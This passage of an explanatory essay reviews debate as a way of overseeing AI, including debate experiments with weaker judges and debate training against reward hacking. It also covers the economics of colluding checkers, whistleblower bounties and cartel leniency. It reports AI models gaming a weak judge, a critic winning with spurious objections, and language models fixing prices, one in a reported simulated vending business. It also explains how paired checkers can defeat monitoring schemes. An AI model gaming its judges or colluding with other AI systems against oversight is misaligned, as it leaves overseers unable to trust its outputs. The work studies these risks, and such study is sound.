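Prover-estimator debate avoids this. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, as before. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. She gains by the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses by the same amount if she is wrong.

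Bob can now answer the false argument about the prime number. He gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90% and adds that exactly one of them is false, so the number is not prime. Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that his figure is too low. If the debate has only one round, the judge then checks the claim. Alice gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was, and she knows no more about that than Bob. In longer debates, Alice breaks the claim she has picked into parts and is rewarded if Bob's figures for the parts are inconsistent with his earlier figure for the whole. The human judge rules only on the last and simplest claim.

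An honest Alice has a harder time. Suppose the number really is prime and Bob gives the same answer as before. Alice can pick any of the ten claims and say that his figure is too low. Although he was completely wrong about the number, this earns her only 0.1 because his error is spread across the ten claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a property they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each part change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ times ε. For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument is a review of medical studies, two-thirds of which find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4. Over five rounds, training would then need about 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal, compared with the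 100,000 needed when an opponent guesses at random.

If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, Bob can defeat them and the judge will wrongly reject the claim. Bob can beat false arguments whether they are stable or not, so the judge doesn't need stability to reject them. Requiring stability rules out many mathematical proofs, where everything may depend on a single line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those formally and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

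The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice knows the answers to the smaller claims she makes and that the judge is right about the simplest ones, so an error shared by both debaters and the judge would go unnoticed. Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts into which she breaks each claim. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by comparing his figures with the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Whether training would find him is an open question. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who then joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

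### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks the evidence. In most of them, the judge had to answer questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between strong language models raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. The software marked genuine quotations from the story, so judges could trust them. These verified quotations are close to the hard evidence that Milgrom and Roberts assumed.

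Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics, coding and logic, among other tasks, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It did beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. But they and others had usually made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of human judges' mistakes in such consultations arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A rival can help counter this, but comparing debate with these consultations is unfair to consultants, who in ordinary use would mostly argue for what they believed.

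Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this handicap. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic also assessed the solution and gave its reasons, so no model had to argue against its own assessment. Debate improved the judge's score over consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

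Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at the task, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked much less for itself and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. If the pattern holds, paying for a critic doesn't help when the judge verifies nothing.

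Where debate did help, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges did not become much more likely to reject correct solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The later rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt, although in theory they are what lets a weak judge settle a hard question. The debates gave the judge a second opinion with something to check, such as an input on which the program failed, but they don't seem to have narrowed the dispute as the theory describes.

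*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. The researchers recruited 507 people online and asked them about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which each argued for a different answer in three short turns. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one answer.

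Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate looks better than it is because the judges in that group happened to start below chance. Their final accuracy was less than eight points above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when Carro and colleagues combined their members' answers after the debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the members discuss the debate added nothing.

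Language models read the same debates as judges, in this case without any false beliefs planted beforehand.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, including the drop for Gemma, a small model whose accuracy fell to no better than guessing after it read the arguments. Its debaters were far more capable than it was, which is the situation debate is meant for. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, so the honest debater did not correct it. The human and machine results are hard to compare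 because most of the models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve.

A wide gap in ability seems to be a problem for other forms of oversight too. Elasky and colleagues report that in four games Engels and colleagues studied in 2025, debate succeeded most often for a given gap between overseer and overseen, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

### Training the rivals against each other

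None of these debaters was trained on the judge's verdicts, although Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of training. A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts has many chances to learn what misleads the judge, so it tends to find answers that are wrong but persuasive, a failure known as reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rival can prevent reward hacking. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge, and never used the correct answers in training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In the baseline, one player, Alice, wrote a solution, and her reward depended on how many of the judge's eight votes accepted it. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, wrote a critique before the judge voted and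 was rewarded for each vote against her. The same model played both parts.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards rose as her solutions got worse, and the judge became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. With Bob, the judge kept this ability much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not then decline, whereas in the baseline it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the absence of a decline is more useful in practice, because without the correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

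When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, reward hacking began sooner, but they could offset this by letting Alice reply to Bob's critique. An extra round of argument therefore helped somewhat in training, though Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit in debates between models that were not being trained.

The result depended on limiting what Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer because length swayed the judge, and he soon won almost every debate, whether or not Alice's solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it, restored the balance, but it may also have kept him from fully explaining real errors. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time with a different model and easier problems. Alice's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.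 Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default unless the designers restrict the players. A critic rewarded for every vote against Alice has as much reason to mislead the judge about her correct solutions as to expose her wrong ones.

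## When do rival checkers collude?

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the two checkers meet once, so neither has to think about what the other will do next time. Real inspectors, auditors and referees often work with the same colleagues for years. A checker who exposes a colleague this month may have his own reports checked by that colleague next month, so both may prefer not to expose each other.

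In the worked example, the agent pays each checker B = 50 to hide the evidence, and the principal pays R = 60 to a checker who exposes a colleague's lie. If the same two checkers visit a new agent every round, each can hide the evidence until one exposes the other, after which both report everything. Hiding brings each checker 50 a round. Exposing the other brings 60 once and nothing afterwards, because there are no more lies to expose.

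The comparison depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the pair may not meet again. A steady 50 a round is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total, so silence holds if B/(1 − δ) is at least R, or

δ ≥ 1 − B/R.

With a reward of 60, the threshold for δ is only 1/6, so the checkers do no better by breaking their silence even if each round has a five-in-six chance of being the last. A reward of 100, the most that Kofman and Lawarrée allow, raises the threshold to 1/2. If δ is above 1/2, no reward within that limit will break the silence. At δ = 0.9, the reward would have to be more than 500.

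The checkers don't need to agree on any of this. Each only has to notice that the other lets faults pass and guess what would happen if he stopped doing the same. Economists call this tacit collusion. The threat of retaliation is credible because reporting is each checker's best choice once he expects the other to report. The 50 could be the value of the hours a checker saves by not looking, or of staying on good terms with the people he checks, rather than a bribe. In that case the principal has no payment or message to discover. But honest reporting in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes silence possible but not certain.

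The punishment P for an exposed liar doesn't appear in the threshold, but it matters if some checkers are honest. Suppose δ is 0.5, one colleague in ten is honest, and a checker can't tell which. If he reports in the first round, he earns 60 nine times in ten, or 54 on average. Hiding the evidence is worth a total of 100 to him if his colleague is corrupt, but an honest colleague will expose him and end the arrangement. With P = 60, hiding is worth 89 on average, so he hides. With P = 450, it is worth 50, so he reports. A few honest checkers can therefore keep the others honest if the punishment is heavy enough.

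### Separating the checkers

A principal with a pool of checkers can keep changing the pairs. Suppose there are 20 checkers, paired at random each round, and δ is 0.9. A checker who exposes a colleague has a one-in-nineteen chance of meeting him again in any later round, so the expected loss from retaliation is about 24. If the reward for exposure is 60, exposing the colleague gains only 10 over hiding, so checkers stay silent. If the reward is 100, the gain is 50, which exceeds the expected loss, so they expose each other.

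This assumes that only the exposed checker retaliates. If he tells the other eighteen and they all retaliate, the cost rises to 450, the same as if the pair had never changed. Dismissing the exposed checker removes the person with the grudge, but his friends may stay. Keeping the checkers anonymous may not help either. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that even strangers who can't identify each other may cooperate if everyone who is betrayed then betrays whomever he meets next. The betrayals spread through the group and eventually reach the person who started them, sooner if the pool is small.

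The exposed checker also can't retaliate until it finds out. If the principal pays the reward at once but keeps the exposure secret for k rounds, the informer can collect R in each of those rounds. The checkers then stay silent only if δᵏ is at least 1 − B/R. With a reward of 100, a delay of four rounds raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.84. But the principal must also delay acting on the faults, since a sudden crackdown would reveal the informer.

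A known last round should also end the checkers' silence, by the same backward reasoning that would make Levine and Modica's loop of audits fail. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both checkers report in it, and therefore in every earlier round, which here benefits the principal. But people don't always reason that far back. In laboratory versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they often cooperate until shortly before the end. The argument also fails if the reward is less than the bribe, since both checkers may then hide the evidence even in the last round.

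### Contracts that enforce silence

Checkers who won't meet again cannot rely on future retaliation, so they need explicit collusion, an agreement backed by payments or deposits. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* describes a contract in which two cloud companies put up deposits to guarantee that both give their client the same wrong answer. Whether the contract works depends on the sums involved.

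The client uses only two companies because a third would cost too much. Amazon's own calculator estimated that companies could save 50% to 69% in typical cases by moving their computing to its cloud. At those rates, using two clouds would cost 62% to 100% as much as doing the work in-house, and using three would cost 93% to 150%. But with only two companies, if both give the same false answer, the client has no other answer to compare it with.

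Suppose each company charges 15 for a computation that costs it 10. The client can't check the result, but he can pay a trusted third party 40 to rerun the computation. Each company leaves a deposit of 60. If the answers match, the client pays both companies and returns the deposits. If only one answer is correct, the other company loses its deposit. The third party gets 40 of it, and the honest company gets the remaining 20 as a bonus. Making up a false answer costs nothing, so the companies' profits are as follows.

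| | Second company computes honestly | Second company submits the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First company computes honestly** | 5, 5 | 25, −60 |
| **First company submits the agreed false answer** | −60, 25 | 15, 15 |

A company earns more by being honest, whatever the other company does. This requires a deposit of more than 50, which is the cost of the computation plus the third party's fee. With a deposit of 50 or less, the bonus would be no larger than the 10 a company saves by submitting the false answer.

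The companies can undo this with their own contract. One company, the ringleader, offers the other a bribe of 4, and each puts up a deposit of 90. If both submit the agreed false answer, they get their deposits back, and the ringleader makes a profit of 11 and the other company 19, compared with 5 each for honest work. If the second company betrays the ringleader by computing honestly, it earns 25 from the client but loses its deposit of 90. The ringleader can afford any bribe below 10, the amount it saves by not computing.

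In this example, the companies' deposits must exceed 81 to make the false answer the second company's best choice even if the ringleader submits nothing. The second company would then lose 60 to the client but collect the ringleader's deposit and bribe, leaving it with 34, compared with 25 for an honest answer. If the client asks for larger deposits, the companies can raise their own by twice as much in response. Both sides get their deposits back when everyone keeps to the deal, so neither has an obvious reason to stop raising them, and the client faces an endless chain of contracts instead of checkers.

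The traitor's contract tries to avoid this escalation. The first company to report the colluders' deal still publicly submits the false answer as promised, so it keeps its colluders' deposit, but it secretly gives the client the correct answer. The client then calls in the third party even though the two public answers match. Each company loses its deposit of 60, but the client pays the traitor 95, which covers its lost deposit, the price of the work and the bonus of 20.

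After paying 10 for the computation and keeping the bribe of 4, the traitor makes 29, compared with 19 for staying loyal. The ringleader loses 64. The client pays only 15 for a correct answer, because the two companies' deposits cover the rest. The ringleader can foresee that any partner would rather betray him, so he never proposes the deal, and both companies compute honestly for 5 each. To discourage reports of deals that don't exist, a company must put up the third party's fee of 40 before reporting one, and it loses that money if neither company has cheated.

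*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* says the companies gain nothing by writing another contract in reply, because once the third party is involved, a company's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of the client's payments, but the companies could write a contract whose terms depend on whether the third party is called in. If the client calls him in after matching answers only when somebody has informed, his involvement proves that there is a traitor. A contract that destroyed both deposits of 90 in that case would turn the traitor's profit of 29 into a loss of 61.

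The client could make such a clause dangerous by also calling in the third party at random, since these checks would trigger the colluders' own penalty. Checking one in ten pairs of matching answers would cost him an average of 4 per job. The colluding companies would then make 30 between them nine times in ten and lose 300 one time in ten, for an average loss of 3. They would make 10 by working honestly.

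The scheme needs an honest third party that can redo the whole computation, though the client never has to pay for this check if the companies behave as predicted. The computation must also give the same result every time, and all the money must come from the people involved, because a competitor of the client who would pay 200 for a false answer could outbid a deposit of 60. In tests on Ethereum in 2017, each contract cost less than $1 in transaction fees.

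### Making silence hard to price

A principal can also make it harder for the parties to agree on a bribe. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, propose splitting a regulator's tasks and information between several regulators, all of whom could be bribed. Each then has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them can make collusion easier to prevent.

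In a simplified example, two damaging claims about a regulated firm may be true. The firm would lose 30 if only one were true and came out, and 100 if both were true and came out. A single regulator who knows that both are true can demand 100 for his silence, so the principal must offer him that much to report them. If a different regulator investigates each claim, one who finds that his claim is true doesn't know whether the other is. To be sure the firm will accept his demand, he can ask for no more than 30. Rewards of just over 30 each, or about 60 in total, are then enough to make both regulators report.

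Laffont and Martimort find that the result holds for different firm preferences and timings, as long as the regulators make only such safe demands. In the example, a regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for 50, hoping that both facts were true. The reward of 30 would then be too small. Separated regulators also look at different facts, so they cannot catch each other lying, which Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme needs them to do.

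Secret, random pay makes a bribe uncertain in another way. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) calculates how much it can save the principal. Suppose an agent gains 50 from a crime and prosecution would cost him 100. The principal discovers half of all false reports and dismisses the checkers who made them. A checker paid more than he could earn elsewhere would lose that premium half the time if he lied, so he refuses bribes of up to half the premium.

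If every checker gets the same premium, it must be 100. A bribe then costs at least 50, which uses up the agent's gain from the crime. With the best random premiums, the principal pays about 31 on average. Half the checkers get no premium and the others get varying amounts up to 100. A token bribe succeeds half the time, a bribe of 25 succeeds two times in three, and a bribe of 50 always succeeds. The agent makes nothing on average from any of them, because the bribes that succeed more often also cost more. In general, random premiums save the principal over 50% if the penalty for the crime is at least twice the gain from it.

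A simpler version uses only two levels of pay. In the example, paying half the checkers 100 and the rest nothing costs 50 on average. Ortner and Chassang compare this to having a few elite inspectors who are harder to bribe than their colleagues. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. A contractor who couldn't tell the police from the ordinary inspectors risked arrest whenever he offered a small bribe.

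But random pay can backfire if the agent is already unsure how honest the checker is. Suppose a bribe of 10 would overcome the scruples of 1% of checkers, a bribe of 50 those of 25%, and a bribe of 100 those of all checkers. The agent faces a penalty of 100. If every checker gets a premium of 40, the agent's best bribe saves him 7.6 on average. If half the checkers get 80 and half get nothing, the average premium is the same, but the best bribe saves him 8.7. Removing the premium from some checkers makes them easier to bribe, and this outweighs what the principal gains by doubling it for the others.

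A principal rarely knows how his checkers' scruples vary, and he can't judge from the number of crimes they report whether random pay is working. Reports could fall because fewer people are committing crimes or because more criminals are paying bribes. Ortner and Chassang cite research on India, where reports of crimes against women rose after more women entered local government, although the actual crime rate fell.

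Their solution is to compare checkers on different pay under the existing policy, while the agents still behave as before. Suppose checkers with premiums of 0, 50 and 100 report crimes in 6%, 9% and 18% of cases. Moving equal numbers of checkers from the middle group to each of the other two would raise the average reporting rate of those moved from 9% to 12%. In that case, the principal should make premiums slightly more unequal, because agents would find it harder to bribe their way out and would commit fewer crimes. This works only for small changes, and after each one the principal must wait for behaviour to settle before comparing again.

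Ortner and Chassang's model has only one checker. The same uncertainty would still make it harder for two rival checkers to stay silent together, because neither would know how much the other could gain by exposing him.

### Fruit pickers and the four-eyes principle

Some of the best evidence that people hold back under competitive pay comes from a British fruit farm. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared the same pickers' output under two pay schemes. At first, their pay depended on how much they picked relative to the others in the field, so picking faster lowered everyone else's pay. Later, the farm paid a piece rate, a set amount per kilogram regardless of what others picked. The average worker picked at least 50% more under the piece rate.

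The pickers held back most when they were working with friends. But concern for others cannot fully explain this, because they held back only where they could watch each other. On crops tall enough to block their view, the change of pay scheme made no such difference. This fits the theory of tacit collusion, in which collusion lasts only if each person can see when another stops cooperating.

Checkers could respond to competition in the same way. Suppose a principal divides a bonus of 100 between two checkers in proportion to the errors each finds. If both find 20, they get 50 each, and if both find 2, they still get 50 each. They can save most of the effort without losing any money, as long as neither starts looking harder. But a farmer can weigh the fruit and see that output is low, whereas a principal who receives four error reports may think the work they checked is good.

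Laboratory studies of bribery have tested a more common safeguard, the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that the principle increased corruption in a standard corruption game. This may be because the wish to make as much money as possible dominated the messages that pairs exchanged while deciding, and crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

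Whether a second official reduces bribery depends on how the two influence each other. If each official would take a bribe 40% of the time and both must independently agree to it, the bribe succeeds 16% of the time. But if they talk it over and a willing official always persuades a reluctant one, it succeeds 64% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for one official alone.

In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), *Do two bribe less than one?*, two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but bribes fell when they played repeatedly, so repetition doesn't always favour corruption, at least in this setting. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the safeguard increased corruption and one in which it reduced it, but the one showing a reduction is Bodenschatz and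 Irlenbusch's, whose results were mixed. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples of how standard anti-corruption measures can be costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

None of this directly tests cross-auditing, because the four-eyes principle adds a second person without paying either one to expose the other. The two therefore share an interest in taking the bribe. Schikora's pairs could also talk before deciding, which Kofman and Lawarrée's checkers may not do. The experiments still show that a principal can't count on a second signature to prevent corruption if both signatories gain by agreeing.

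### Software that learns to keep prices high

Economists have studied tacit collusion between software agents mainly in pricing. In the standard reference, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error which prices earned it the most, given the previous round's prices. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

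The pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. In the main experiment, with two sellers, profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to the high price. The same threat of retaliation keeps two checkers silent. Collusion weakened with more sellers but didn't end, as profits still rose 64% of the way with three sellers and 56% with four. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, far more than they would get in most real markets or audit teams.

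Language models don't need such long training, because they already know a lot about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked models to set prices for long-run profit. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level, again without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models' concern about starting a price war, which can keep a model from undercutting a rival even if the two never communicate.

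Later experiments have let models talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that sellers in a simulated market were more likely to collude when they could exchange messages, and that some models colluded more readily than others. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had arranged fixed prices with its competitors in a simulated vending-machine business. Its instructions were to make as much money as possible and didn't mention price-fixing. The collusion in both cases was explicit, but as in the pricing experiments, the models found a profitable arrangement that nobody had suggested to them.

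Pricing results don't by themselves show that models would collude as auditors. A seller who raises his price earns more as soon as his rival follows, whereas two checkers gain from silence only if somebody bribes them or if they want to avoid the effort of checking. Neither motive is likely to matter much in the debates that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, because one side's reward is the other's loss, so the two cannot both gain from a false answer. Both could still put in less effort if they wanted to avoid it.

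Sellers see each other's prices every round, so a price cut is easy to detect and punish. But unless a checker has found a fault himself, he can't tell whether a colleague who filed a clean report hid one, missed one, or had nothing to find.

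## Do bounties for whistleblowers work, and what false reports do they draw?

A nurse whose clinic bills the government for visits that never took place knows about the fraud from working there, and she may be able to copy the appointment book. Insiders like her can check work more cheaply than anyone a principal could hire, because they come across the evidence while doing their jobs. But they may lose those jobs for reporting it, while the benefit goes to taxpayers or shareholders. A bounty gives them part of that benefit.

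### A share of the money recovered

The US False Claims Act, passed in 1863, lets someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government sue the company on the government's behalf. The government can take over the case or leave it to the whistleblower. If the company loses, it owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30% of the recovery. A $10 million fraud could therefore earn the whistleblower $4.5 million to $9 million.

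Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to 30 September 2025, the highest annual total so far, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of this came from whistleblowers' suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 investigations.

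Not all of this money has been collected. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. Whistleblowers received only $330 million that year, about 6% of what their suits brought in, according to the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026). The 15% minimum would have been nearly $800 million. Some shares may not be final yet, and some recoveries may have had little to do with the whistleblowers' original claims.

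The SEC runs a similar programme for breaches of securities law, except that the whistleblower only sends a tip and the SEC decides whether to bring a case. If the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 and more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

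The programme has not clearly recovered since. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, total payouts seemed slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was the lowest in the programme's history, as Wang (2026) reported in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

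A bounty that depends on the recovery gives insiders less reason to report small frauds. If an employee expects reporting to cost him $500,000 in lost earnings, and gives the case a one-in-four chance of success, he needs a bounty of at least $2 million. With a 20% share, the case must recover at least $10 million. Such a bounty can also reward waiting, since a fraud that runs for another year usually does more damage. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

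### Immunity for the first to confess

Members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices, all know about the offence and are all guilty of it. Under a leniency programme, the first to hand over evidence pays a reduced fine or none, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States has offered full immunity to the first informant since 1993, and the European Union since 2002. In the vitamins cartels of the 1990s, Hoffmann-La Roche paid a European fine of 462 million euros, while Rhône-Poulenc, which had reported the cartels, paid nothing.

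Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2006), in *The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels*, asked whether the authority should offer a reward as well as immunity. They assumed that firms must communicate to collude and that doing so leaves hard evidence. In an example built on their model, each of two firms earns 10 a year if they compete and 20 if they collude. A firm that undercuts its partner earns 30 for one year, after which both compete permanently. The authority finds the evidence one year in ten and fines each firm 50, so the expected fine is 5 a year. Each firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's.

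Colluding permanently is worth 150 to each firm. Undercutting the partner is worth 115, or 120 if the firm also reports the cartel and receives immunity. Immunity adds only 5 because that is the fine the firm would otherwise expect to pay. The cartel survives unless the authority adds a reward of more than 30, which it could pay out of the other firm's fine. Aubert and colleagues cite Giancarlo Spagnolo's earlier result that an authority on a limited budget should reward only the first firm to report and give it all the fines the others pay.

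If the authority stopped watching an industry after paying a reward of 50, the two firms could take turns reporting each other every year, and each would get back in rewards what it paid in fines. Aubert and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the authority watches an industry closely once somebody has exposed a cartel there. Their model may understate the effect of immunity in the United States, where it can keep executives out of prison as well as save the firm a fine. Two US Justice Department officials considered the fear of prison a major reason for the programme's success.

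Aubert and colleagues argue that rewards for individual employees can deter cartels even more effectively than rewards for firms. In the example, colluding is worth 50 more to a firm than competing. If the authority offers 20 to any employee who proves the cartel, the firm has to pay each employee who knows about it at least 20 to stay silent. With three such employees, this costs at least 60, which is more than the firm gains from colluding. Kofman and Lawarrée's agent had the same problem when he had to split his bribe between two checkers.

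Firms might respond to such rewards by keeping more information from their own staff, hesitating to dismiss anyone who knew too much, or avoiding legitimate cooperation with other firms. Aubert and colleagues think careful design could reduce these side effects. They also note that rewards give people a reason to keep incriminating documents they would otherwise destroy.

Convictions rose sharply after leniency began. In 1999, US authorities secured more in cartel fines than in the entire previous century of antitrust law. But legislators had also raised the maximum fines, and convictions don't measure how many cartels escaped. In a laboratory, researchers can observe every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had participants play firms that repeatedly set prices and could illegally discuss them. Fines without leniency reduced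 the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged more, because members punished undercutting by reporting the cartel, which led to fines. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when participants were rewarded for reporting.

### Evidence from fraud cases

Nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported, so evidence on rewards outside the laboratory is indirect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where False Claims Act bounties are often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries.

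This fits the idea that bounties encourage insiders to report, but the comparison is only a correlation, and health care differs from other industries in more than its bounties. A bounty also has to make up for the harm that reporting can do to an employee's career. In 82% of the cases in the same study where the employee's name became known, the employee had lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

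Exposing a fraud can save far more than the court recovers, because the company and others like it may stop. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis used claims data from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, to study how spending changed after several successful whistleblower suits. He estimated that settlements worth $1.9 billion had saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. These were successful cases over large sums, so the average suit probably saves much less per dollar of settlement.

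Money could also deter people who would have reported out of conscience. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which employees could expose a fraud that benefited their firm and harmed others. Financial rewards made employees significantly more likely to report it, and did little to weaken the influence of the approval or disapproval they expected from others. When the public could judge whistleblowers but wasn't very aware of the harm, fewer people reported the fraud.

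### When payment backfired

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) ran a field experiment with people who, unlike the participants in the experiment above, were reporting colleagues they had worked beside for years. In a confidential phone survey, he asked 2,040 employees at 151 schools in three Afghan provinces which of their colleagues had been absent. A few months earlier, auditors making surprise visits to schools in the region had found about 18% of staff missing, some because they had second jobs.

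Fiorin varied two things at random. Only some employees could earn a reward for each absent colleague they named. Some were told that the ministry might receive their reports and what penalties absentees might face, while others were promised that the reports would stay with the researchers. The table gives the share of employees in each group who reported at least one recent absence.

| | No reward | Reward |
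|---|---|---|
| **Colleagues might face punishment** | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| **Reports stay with the researchers** | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Without a reward, employees reported more than twice as often when reports could have consequences, so many of them evidently wanted the ministry to act. Under those conditions, offering a reward cut reporting by about a third. The reward can't simply have been too small, since the same amount nearly doubled reporting when nobody could get into trouble. Fiorin's explanation is that people objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In interviews a few months later, 41.7% thought it wrong to report absence even without a reward, and 69.0% had reservations about doing it for money. The reward backfired only in schools where most of the staff opposed paid reporting.

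However, it did not produce more false accusations. The reports were equally accurate in all four groups, and employees whom auditors had found missing on surprise visits were three times as likely to be reported as those found at work. Reports could still be wrong. If 18% of staff were missing, about 60% of the reports would be about people whom the auditors had found at work, although these people could have been absent on another day.

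Many of the schools were in small, close-knit communities, and nobody had hired the teachers to check each other. A professional auditor may be less reluctant to take a bounty, since reporting faults is part of the job. Even the modest rate of unpaid reporting was useful to the ministry, because at half of the schools at least one person was willing to report.

### Retaliation

Three-quarters of the employees in Fiorin's experiment thought they might face problems if they reported an absence. These employees were about eight percentage points less likely to report one than the others. A promise of confidentiality helps little when only two or three people could have known, because the accused can work out who reported him.

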